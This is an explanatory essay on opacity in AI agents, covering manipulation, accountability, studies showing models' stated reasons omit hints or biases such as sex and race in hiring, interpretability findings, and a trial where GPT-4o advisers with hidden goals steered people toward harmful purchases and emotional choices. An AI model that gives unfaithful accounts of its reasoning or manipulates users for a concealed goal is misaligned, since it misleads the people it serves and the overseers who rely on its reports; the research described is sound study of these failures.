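# Opacity in Autonomous AI Agents: Explanation, Manipulation and Accountability

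## Opacity, manipulation and accountability: the basic ideas

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over several steps, taking actions such as sending messages, running code or buying things without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to deal with customers and write software, and individuals use them to shop, make bookings and search for information. An agent is opaque to someone with a stake in what it does when that person cannot find out why it acted, what it was instructed to do or who owns it. Opaque agents raise three ethical problems: explaining what an agent did, noticing when it manipulates someone, and deciding who is accountable for any harm it causes. The vocabulary for discussing these problems predates AI agents, and much of it comes from debates about medical consent, advertising and the conduct of public officials.

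### Agents and the people behind them

Suppose a customer writes to her phone company to cancel her contract, and an AI agent answers. It looks up her account, works out the notice period and offers a discount. When she accepts, it changes the contract and emails a confirmation. No employee reads the exchange before the agent acts. An older chatbot would only have explained how to cancel.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes agents as AI models with tools such as a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products, uses a stricter definition. It counts a system as an agent only if it can work with little oversight, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change something outside the conversation and handle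 vague instructions across related tasks. The phone company's agent might be too narrow to meet this definition, but it changes a person's contract with nobody checking, which is enough to raise the ethical problems.

The developer trains the underlying model, the operator deploys the agent and gives it instructions, and the user interacts with it. Here the phone company is the operator and the customer is the user. The developer is probably a separate firm, since nearly all the agents in the index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is when it trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and runs the product. When the roles are split, each party knows only part of how the agent works and is used. A platform that sells agent-building tools cannot foresee every use, as Staufer and colleagues point out, and the business that buys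 the tools cannot inspect the model.

### Three sources of opacity

Discussions of opacity in machine learning usually start with a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three sources of it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, summarizes them. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a firm keeps its training data or code to itself. The second is the observer's lack of technical knowledge. The third is a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematics and human reasoning, so that even an expert with full access cannot explain the system's workings in terms people can follow. All three can apply to the phone company's agent at once. The company does not publish the agent's instructions, the customer could not read the code if she had it, and the developer cannot trace how the model arrived at a particular sentence.

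Burrell's distinction matters because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy, a point that *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies to the governance of AI. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and an expert witness can interpret them for a judge, but neither step helps much with a model that even experts cannot understand.

Companies can gain from blurring the distinction between inscrutable mathematics and secrecy that somebody chose. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the debate about AI dwells too much on the first and too little on the second. Firms and public bodies usually defend chosen secrecy on the grounds that disclosure would give away trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg accept both grounds in some cases but think decision-makers overuse them. Gaming,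 for instance, is possible only when four conditions hold together: the system relies on an imperfect proxy for the quality it should measure, people can change the trait they learn about, the change is worth the effort and expense, and it improves their result without making them more deserving. A loan applicant cannot game a bank's choice of training data, so the risk of gaming does not justify hiding that choice.

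Cofone and Strandburg extend the argument to agents, and it is convincing for one part of an agent, its instructions. Operators typically write these in ordinary language, so a customer who cannot see them is prevented by a company's decision rather than by any mathematical obstacle.

### Why a trained network has no rules to read

Genuine inscrutability has a different origin. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. The phone company's old system might have contained a line that gave any customer who asked to leave after two years a ten per cent discount, and an auditor could have found and read that line.

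A neural network, the kind of program behind today's agents, consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. An algorithm, rather than a developer, sets the weights during training. The network processes an enormous number of examples, and when its output is wrong, the algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The developer ends up with a file of billions of numbers. Anyone with access can print out every one of them, but no single number represents a policy on discounts. The network's behavior on discounts comes from very many weights acting together, and the same weights also affect much of its other behavior.

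Size alone would make an agent hard to understand. People can follow a short list of if-then rules but not a million nested ones, even if each rule is simple. Training adds another difficulty. Besides not knowing what a network has learned, researchers have a poor understanding of how it learned it, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls learning opacity. The paper compares networks with complex systems in nature, where small initial differences can grow into large ones. Two networks that start with different random weights, or process the same examples in a different order, can turn out differently. A developer therefore often cannot say which examples led the agent to bring up cancellation fees so readily.

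Lack of time can also keep a model opaque. Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that even a competent engineer may never understand a model, because it has too many connections to check and a new version may arrive before the check is done. Researchers have methods for interpreting parts of a network, but the opacity that remains is more dangerous when a system acts autonomously. In Wood and Rebera's example, an opaque system mistakes an unarmed person for a threat and alerts a security officer, who looks at the video and sees the error. A system that responded without an officer's review would act on that error.

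### Unknown owners and crowds of agents

Burrell wrote about systems that classify and rank. Agents also go out and deal with strangers, which brings two further kinds of opacity.

People dealing with an agent may not know who runs it, or even that it is an AI. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI. Seven agents had stable published identifiers that websites could recognise, while six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could verify where they came from. These figures come from public documents at the end of 2025, not tests, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their makers write down. Even so, there is often little evidence for attribution, which means establishing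 which agent, operator or instruction an act came from. A signature that identifies the product would still not identify the person who gave the order.

When many agents act together, it can also be impossible to work out which of them caused an outcome. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes how one agent can persuade another, feed it false premises or threaten it with consequences for its task, so a message from somebody else's system may cause an agent's act. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of robots working after an earthquake. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot, takes another route, meets an uncharted obstacle and arrives hours late, and the condition of the wounded worsens. The human operator questions both robots and traces the problem to a rule that allowed a request for a new aerial map only when the existing one,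 then two hours old, was at least a day old. The inquiry succeeds because every robot kept the relevant information and answered truthfully to the same person. Agents that belong to rival companies may not keep that information or answer truthfully to one person.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

An agent that talks to people can influence them by better or worse means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes several. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the person can weigh, and it works only if they hold up. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias. Deception, which the study treats as a special case of manipulation, deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's choices.

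The phone company's agent persuades the customer if it gives her an accurate and fair list of what she would lose by leaving. It deceives her if it knowingly invents a cancellation fee, and coerces her if it threatens to block her number. It can also manipulate her using only true statements. For example, it might learn that she has an elderly father and repeatedly mention the tiny chance of a missed emergency call during the switch, so that she decides out of fear rather than by weighing the reasons.

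Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure, and describes difficulties for each. One proposal that bears directly on AI agents is that a manipulator hides his real aim. Iago, for example, succeeds because Othello takes him for a friend. The standard objection is that manipulation can be open, as when a teenager nags for a new phone.

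Manipulation does not require a hidden goal, though one probably helps, since people examine advice less closely when they mistake the adviser's purpose. An agent has a hidden goal when its operator has given it a goal that the user does not know about. This definition applies whether or not the agent itself intends anything, because the operator who wrote the instruction certainly did.

The case is harder when nobody wrote such an instruction and the agent learned the habit in training. An account by the philosopher Michael Klenk, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, might cover this case. It treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences people without caring whether the method shows them real reasons. A company could be negligent in that way even if it never told its agent to manipulate anyone.

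Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two harms of manipulation: the process harms a person by bypassing their reason, whatever the result, and the outcome harms them if they end up believing or doing something against their own interest. In their experiments, which involved 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how likely it was to change people's beliefs or behaviour. Frequent use of these techniques in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that they worked, and a person's change of mind is also weak evidence that the model used them.

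### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Since Aristotle, philosophers have generally held that this requires control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who injects a drug that the factory mislabelled lacks knowledge. Neither excuse holds if the person is at fault for lacking control or knowledge, as a driver who skipped every service would be.

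That qualification matters a great deal for the operator of an opaque agent. The phone company did not know that its agent would invent a fee, but it may well have known that agents sometimes invent things, and it put one in charge of contracts anyway. Some philosophers argue that nobody meets both conditions when a machine is sufficiently autonomous, which would leave a responsibility gap. Wood and Rebera would not fill that gap by blaming the machine, because they hold that machines execute processes and do not, strictly speaking, decide or choose.

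Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator or a parliament. In ancient Athens, as Cranefield and Oren recount, elected officials had to defend their record before the citizens' assembly ten times a year. Those who lost the vote that followed could face a jury that had the power to exile or execute them. Modern forums have milder remedies, such as correcting the error, ordering compensation or changing the procedure so that the failure does not recur.

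The word "accountability" is also used more loosely. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. The definition with an actor and a forum is useful because one can check it against a case, by asking who the forum is and whether it can get answers and act on them. Under this definition, a company that publishes a log of everything its agent does but answers to nobody about the contents is transparent but not accountable.

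Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or face a penalty for it. Liability often accompanies blame but does not require it. In many legal systems the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful, and an employer must pay for harm that an employee does on the job.

### How the problems connect, and where they come apart

Suppose the phone company's agent falsely told the customer that leaving would cost her 200 dollars, and she stayed. The company may have instructed the agent to keep customers by any means. Or its instructions may have been innocent, but training may have left the model with a tendency to make up figures. The agent may also have taken the fee from an outdated web page or received a wrong number from another firm's billing agent. The customer sees the same sentence in each case. If the company gave the instruction,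 it manipulated her and deserves the blame, but if the page was out of date, the false fee was a mistake and the blame falls on whoever neglected the page.

With a faithful explanation, one that names the factors that actually produced the sentence, we could tell these stories apart. Many agents produce text that looks like such an explanation, but it can sound right without being faithful. Models now commonly write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this written reasoning, or chain of thought, was visible to users in 10 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined. When nobody has a true account of why an agent acted, manipulation is harder to prove, because its definition depends on how the influence worked and what lay behind it. Blame is also harder to assign, because control and knowledge depend on what caused the act and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

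However, the link is not strict. A court can make the phone company pay for the false fee simply because the company's agent stated it, without finding out which story is true. The customer gets her money back but may never learn whether anyone meant to mislead her.

Regulators can also hold decision-makers accountable without looking inside the model. Cofone and Strandburg propose that regulators examine how many errors a system makes, of which types, and which groups bear them. These figures reveal no trade secrets, and a suspicious pattern would oblige the decision-maker to justify it or disclose more. For example, if the agent's mistakes about fees nearly always kept customers from leaving, the phone company would have to explain why. This approach requires many comparable decisions, so it doesn't work for a single strange act by one agent.

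## A hiring model's stated reasons: can an AI explain its own decision?

Suppose an employer's screening model rejects an applicant and writes that she has never managed a budget. That may be true, but it may not explain the decision, because the model might have rejected her even if she had. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested rejections of this form on six small open models, whose weights anyone can download. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, many of them films, rather than job applicants. Like a screening model, though, the models picked one candidate and named something that a rival lacked.

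In one test, Rastogi gave the model Llama-3.1-8B short profiles of six films and asked which of two films had the director who died later. The model chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and wrote that it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence to that profile giving a year of death and asked again from scratch. The sentence was false, but the model had objected only that the information was missing. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, about a season of Chilean football, the model kept its original choice. It also kept that choice when Rastogi added either sentence to the profile of a third film, which the model had never mentioned.

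The results were mixed across 1,264 such rejections. In the first group of three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice in 25 cases where adding the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7. In most of the roughly 380 comparisons, both sentences had the same effect. A second group of models and a six-option version of the quiz showed the same tendency, but not strongly enough to rule out chance. The clearest effect was in the six-option quiz, where an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected rival's profile than to the third film's, by 36 cases to 9. The position of an edit can therefore affect these models' choices regardless of its content. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile contained the fact the model had called missing. Rastogi concludes that whether the stated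 reason caused the original decision is "still unknown".

### Changing the file and asking again

Rastogi uses a counterfactual test. The model rejects an applicant and gives a reason, the tester edits the file so that the reason no longer holds, and the model decides again with no record of its first answer. If the reason mattered, the decision should change at least some of the time.

In an invented example, a model rejects 100 applicants, each time on the grounds that they have never managed a budget. An auditor adds a line about managing a budget to every file, and the model now accepts 40 of them. In a second copy of the original files, the auditor adds an equally long line about a swimming club, and the model accepts 15. So for at least 25 applicants, the content of the budget line made the difference, not just the fact that the file was edited. Without the swimming club control, the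 auditor would have reported 40. The control matters because language models are sensitive to small changes. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that removing a comma can change a model's output, and that the same model can give different answers to the same input on different runs.

The 60 applicants whom the model still rejects are harder to interpret. Some may also lack a required degree, so the complaint about budgets could be a real reason for rejection without being decisive. For others, it may not have affected the decision. The results for the 25 are also inconclusive. If the model marked an applicant down for her age, adding a line about budgets might outweigh that penalty, and the stated reason would pass the test even though she was rejected because of her age.

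The auditor therefore also has to change facts that the explanations leave out. Suppose 12 of the 100 rejections become acceptances when women's first names are replaced with men's, none do when they are replaced with other women's names, and no explanation mentions sex. The explanations are then incomplete, the term Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) use in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* for explanations that omit a factor that influenced the answer. They call an explanation unsound if it cites a factor that had no influence. A faithful explanation must have neither fault, but a letter can have either even if everything it says about the applicant is true.

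### What screening models leave out

Luo and colleagues cite an older, clear example of incomplete explanations from a 2025 study by Matton and colleagues. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with excellent problem-solving skills. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited traits and skills in more than four fifths of cases but never mentioned sex. In one, the older candidate's age had become an advantage, as a sign of life experience.

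*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same fault in seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model read résumés with a job description for a software engineer and decided whether to interview each candidate. A second language model proposed attributes that might matter and produced pairs of résumés that differed in only one. The researchers counted an attribute as an unmentioned influence if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the written reasoning cited it in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the two résumés received different decisions.

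Five of the seven models favoured women in this way, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans. The shifts were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured candidates who knew Spanish, which the job did not require. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, a single sentence about religion changed the decision from rejection to approval. The stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were an insurmountable concern, while the stated reason for the approval was that creditworthiness outweighed the same debts.

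Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift, fair or unfair, and they warn that its direction may partly reflect other features of the résumés they used. They also tested only one occupation, so the preference for women might not hold for nurses or chief executives. There is much stronger evidence that the explanations leave out influential factors. A shift of 4 percentage points means 40 more interviews per 1,000 applications under one set of names than under the other, yet each of the 1,000 explanations can look sensible. Neither an applicant reading her own letter nor a manager reading the letters one at a time could detect the shift.

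Some models mentioned applicants' attributes much more often than others. GPT-4.1 mentioned one attribute related to race in 6 per cent of its ordinary responses, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 67.5 per cent. Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background in her favour and sometimes described it as irrelevant. Readers of Grok's reasoning at least learn that it picked up the attribute, but they would still need to test any claim that the attribute was irrelevant.

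### The hint test

Influences like these show up only in statistics over many files. The hint test makes an influence easier to detect by planting it. The tester asks a model a multiple-choice question and notes the answer, say A. The tester then repeats the question with a hint toward a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint very probably caused the change, since nothing else is different. The tester then checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

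Turpin and colleagues introduced tests of this general kind in 2023. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 74.8 per cent, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 study.

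How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They mentioned a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given a certain answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent. In hiring, the nearest equivalent to these social hints might be a manager's friendly remark about one applicant, left in the file. If the pattern carries over, a model's explanation would tend to omit the influence of such a remark.

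Young also searched the written reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared in the reasoning about 87.5 per cent of the time and in the answer about 28.6 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An applicant normally receives only the final answer, so an employer who keeps the reasoning may hold a much better account of the decision than the one it sends out.

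### Who does the grading

The measured rate at which models acknowledge hints in their reasoning depends heavily on how that reasoning is graded. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three automatic graders on the same 10,276 cases. A search for fixed phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4 per cent. The same search, with a panel of three language models judging the cases it missed, gave 82.6 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 as sole judge gave 69.7 per cent. The models' rankings also changed, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B coming first under the search with the panel and seventh under Claude.

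The graders used different criteria. A model's reasoning might note the professor's view, work through the chemistry and arrive at the professor's answer. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge, who requires the text to present the professor's view as a reason for the answer, may well not. On hints of this type, the two approaches gave acknowledgement rates of 96.8 and 53.9 per cent respectively. The stricter criterion is surely the right one for a job applicant, because a letter that mentions her age in passing does not disclose that she was rejected for it.

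Simpler mistakes can distort results just as much. Rastogi's first program for reading the models' answers sometimes recorded a film as the model's choice when the model had just rejected it. This happened in 17.1 per cent of the responses that Rastogi could check, and it would have produced six statistically significant results instead of four. Exact percentages from a single grader therefore deserve some suspicion. The finding that models often omit what influenced them is more reliable, because it holds under every grader.

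### Do larger models explain themselves better?

The 2026 results on model size appear to conflict. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models carry out the counterfactual test themselves. Each model classified a text, such as a film review as positive or negative, and then edited it as little as possible to change its own verdict. A fresh run on the edited text showed whether the edit had worked. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Young, by contrast, found almost no relation between size and whether models mentioned hints.

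The two tests probably measure different things. To edit a review successfully, a model has to identify which words drive its verdict. To pass the hint test, it also has to mention the influence in its explanation, and a model can do the first without the second. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) offer some direct evidence for this in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They trained two small models to predict whether an inserted phrase had changed their answers. The models became fairly good at it, but their explanations still failed to mention the phrases.

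Cheah and colleagues then rewarded the models for mentioning a phrase when, and only when, it had made a difference. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, where 1 is a perfect match. So developers can train for disclosure, at least in small models. But training on one kind of influence, such as random words, carried over weakly or not at all to another, such as the user's own opinion. A developer would therefore have to know roughly what kind of influence to train on, and people worry most about the kinds nobody has thought of.

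### The case that explanations help

Hint tests look only for failures, so they can make a useful tool seem worthless. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases on topics such as heart disease, income and whether an employee would soon leave a company. Other language models, acting as observers, saw the first case and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

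The measure is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. If an observer guesses right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 86 per cent with it, the gain is (0.86 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 30 per cent. The models scored from 11 to about 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks. Explanations improved with model size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend with size among the leading commercial ones.

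Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. But such failures did not usually involve protected traits. In the questions about income, explanations misled most when education or occupation changed, and changes of sex or race made no difference. Mayne and colleagues think the failures come more from models' difficulty in putting a complicated weighing of factors into words than from concealment of bias.

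Luo and colleagues applied the same measure to two small models, on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. The scores fell below zero, meaning that an observer who read the explanation did worse than one who ignored it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that explanations are informative when ordinary, respectable factors drive a decision and misleading when something else does. That would reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic findings. If so, a rejected applicant who suspects that something else drove the decision can't rely on the model's explanation to find out.

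Luo and colleagues propose getting around the problem by changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes from the file everything the explanation did not cite as a reason, and the first model decides again from what remains. In the nurse example, the new decision would rest on a file with no mention of sex. On the questions with hints, this method raised the correlation between what influenced the answer and what the explanation cited as reasons from about 0.3 to about 0.9. It should work less well where an acceptable fact reveals an unacceptable one. For example, if the explanation cites an applicant's leadership as captain of a women's rugby team, the file will still reveal her sex.

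### Looking inside the network

The tests so far infer a model's reasons from its inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to the network itself can also look for the computation behind an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One process roughly estimated the total while another, running in parallel, worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

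The sum is right and the school method is a valid way to reach it, but the researchers found that the model used a different method. Training can explain this mismatch without any intention to deceive. The model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and it separately learned to add through whatever adjustments to its weights produced correct totals. Similarly, a hiring model could have learned the language of fair selection from thousands of human resources documents, while its method of selecting candidates developed separately.

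No test of inputs and outputs could have revealed this, because both methods give 95. But the analysis of the model's internals captured only part of the computation, and even a short prompt took the researchers hours to analyse. A hiring prompt would be much longer, since a résumé and a job description can easily run to a thousand words.

Anthropic's later technique, the Jacobian lens, takes each word in the model's vocabulary and, according to Anthropic, finds the internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some future point. An investigator could use it to check whether words such as "woman" or "older" are active inside a model whose written reasoning is all about problem-solving. Such activity would only be a clue, since a model can represent a fact without using it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside reader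 to write, predicts that the lens will be a "useful (but limited)" tool that helps auditors form hypotheses about odd behaviour. To test whether the model used the fact, the auditor would still have to change the file and run the decision again.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to build an automatic detector. They tracked the internal activity of two open models across layers and over the course of the written reasoning, then trained a simple classifier to separate faithful from unfaithful examples. It clearly outperformed a language model that judged the text alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, was about 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. At that level, a detector given 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations would misjudge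 about 50 of them. That might be good enough to select decisions for an auditor to examine, but it is far too unreliable to establish why a particular applicant was rejected. The method also requires access to the model's internal states, which an employer who rents a commercial model does not have.

### Why explain at all?

The argument so far has assumed that the applicant has some claim to an explanation. The usual reason given is that she could use one. If the employer's file confuses her with somebody of the same name, she can have it corrected. If the model marked her down for her age, she can contest the decision. If she lacks experience with budgets, she can plan to gain some or apply elsewhere. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh derives a moral right, as distinct from a legal one, from uses like these. She argues that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy,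 which means being able to represent their own interests to those who make decisions about them. On this view, the claim is stronger when more is at stake, so a streaming service does not wrong anyone by failing to explain a film recommendation.

These uses also show why faithfulness matters morally. Suppose an applicant trusts the letter, spends a year learning to manage budgets and then meets the same unmentioned obstacle. She is worse off than if the employer had told her nothing. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". They also cite experiments in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They propose that people read such explanations as arguments to examine, not as reports of what happened inside the model. This suits a doctor who can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's notes,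 but it helps a rejected applicant much less, since she has neither the other candidates' files nor any say in the decision.

The employer's obligation would depend on how the applicant wants to use the explanation. To correct an error, she needs only the facts that the model received, which the employer can supply without understanding the network. To help her plan, the employer could run a counterfactual test on her file and report which changes would have altered the result. A complaint of discrimination usually needs more than one file, because a shift of 3 to 5 points is visible only across many decisions. Her claim to an explanation therefore leads to a claim that someone she can trust should examine all applicants' results, which is close to what Cofone and Strandburg propose for regulators.

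### Is this a double standard?

People cannot reliably report their own reasons either. In an experiment that Rastogi cites, participants chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had not chosen. At most 26 per cent noticed. The others justified a choice they had not made. A human recruiter who writes "not quite the right fit" may be no better than a language model at identifying the real cause of the decision.

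In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues base an objection on evidence of this kind. They suspect that people demand too much transparency from machines because they overestimate how transparent other people are. We accept a judge's explanation in terms of what the judge believed and was trying to achieve, without asking for a record of neural activity. They argue that machines should have to meet the same standard and no higher one.

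This argument is persuasive against demands for a complete account of the network, because a printout of the weights would not help the applicant to contest, correct or plan anything. But the explanations in the hiring studies fail by the standard that Zerilli and colleagues themselves accept. "We preferred her because she is a woman" is an ordinary reason of the kind people give each other. The nurse explanations left it out and offered problem-solving skills instead, and one can object to that without asking for more than a human recruiter could in principle provide.

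Jocelyn Maclure, in *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), replies that the comparison is between a single human mind and a single network, and leaves out the institutions around the human. A recruiter sits on a panel with colleagues who can question their judgement, and an unsuccessful applicant may be able to appeal to someone else. These arrangements exist partly because individuals are poor at knowing and reporting their own reasons. A company that replaces the panel with a model removes these safeguards unless it builds new ones. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) and defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations algorithms should be more transparent than people.

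Two practical differences between hiring models and human recruiters support holding the models to a higher standard. First, a prejudiced recruiter affects the applicants of one firm, while a popular model can apply the same unmentioned preference at thousands of firms, so a person it marks down can't easily avoid it by applying elsewhere. Second, models are much easier to test. A recruiter who reads the same résumé twice remembers it, but a model can judge a hundred altered copies without remembering the others. Because testing is easy, it is reasonable to expect employers to do more of it, and an employer who never ran the test has a weak excuse for not knowing what it would have shown.

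The objection still matters when the choice is between a model and a person. If an employer drops a model because its explanations are imperfect and goes back to recruiters whose reasons nobody examines, applicants may be worse off. A fair comparison puts both through the same test. Researchers have tested human recruiters for decades by sending employers matched applications under different names and counting the replies.

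## Advisers with a hidden goal: what happens to the people they advise

People who take an AI agent's advice make the decision themselves, so they may see nothing to ask about, even if the operator told the agent which way to steer them. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, knows that someone else decided against her and can ask why. In several recent experiments, researchers gave an AI adviser a hidden goal and measured what the people it advised then believed or chose. Some of these advisers changed a large share of decisions, but the AI changed very little in the longest experiment, which was also the closest to ordinary use.

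### A trial with 233 people

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 participants each made three decisions. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss pill and an online clothes shop. Others chose how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and a critical employer. Each scenario described what the person needed and offered four options, only one of them good. In the shopping scenarios, one bad option looked like a scam, another went over budget by including features the person hadn't asked for, and the third was cheap at first but came with a subscription that eventually cost more than the budget allowed. In the emotional scenarios, the bad options were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an adviser for at least ten turns.

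All the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A neutral one was instructed to serve the user. A second had a hidden goal of earning points, with 100 if the user came to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

| Percentage of decisions or participants | Neutral adviser | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
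|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3 | 61.4 | 59.6 |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Purchases: found the adviser helpful | 97.5 | 86.8 | 78.9 |
| Purchases: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0 | 13.2 | 28.9 |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
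| Emotional: found the adviser helpful | 87.1 | 86.4 | 75.6 |
| Emotional: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5 | 8.1 | 9.7 |

The hidden goal more than doubled the rate of harmful switches in purchases and more than tripled it in the emotional scenarios. The paper's abstract gives the rate for purchases with the neutral adviser as 35.8 per cent, but 28.3 per cent is very probably correct. The results sort every decision into one of four categories, and their shares add up to 100 per cent only with the lower figure.

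Counting people who preferred a harmful option from the start and kept it, 45 per cent of purchase decisions ended on a harmful option with the neutral adviser and 71 per cent with either of the two manipulative advisers. The manipulative advisers therefore led to roughly one extra harmful choice in every four purchases. Part of that difference came from the neutral adviser's help, which moved nearly a third of decisions to the best option.

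The list of tactics barely increased the harm, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. This slightly overstates the result, because the adviser without the list still had each participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. A shop that tells its assistant to recommend the house brand does less than this. The trial does show that an operator needs no expertise in manipulation, because GPT-4o could supply the methods.

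In the purchases, the list did make people more suspicious, with more than twice as many participants mentioning a possible hidden motive when the adviser had it. Others may have had doubts they didn't mention, since the researchers had not asked about motives. Still, about four in five of those who dealt with the adviser with the list found that adviser helpful. A company could therefore collect high customer ratings for an agent that was working against its customers.

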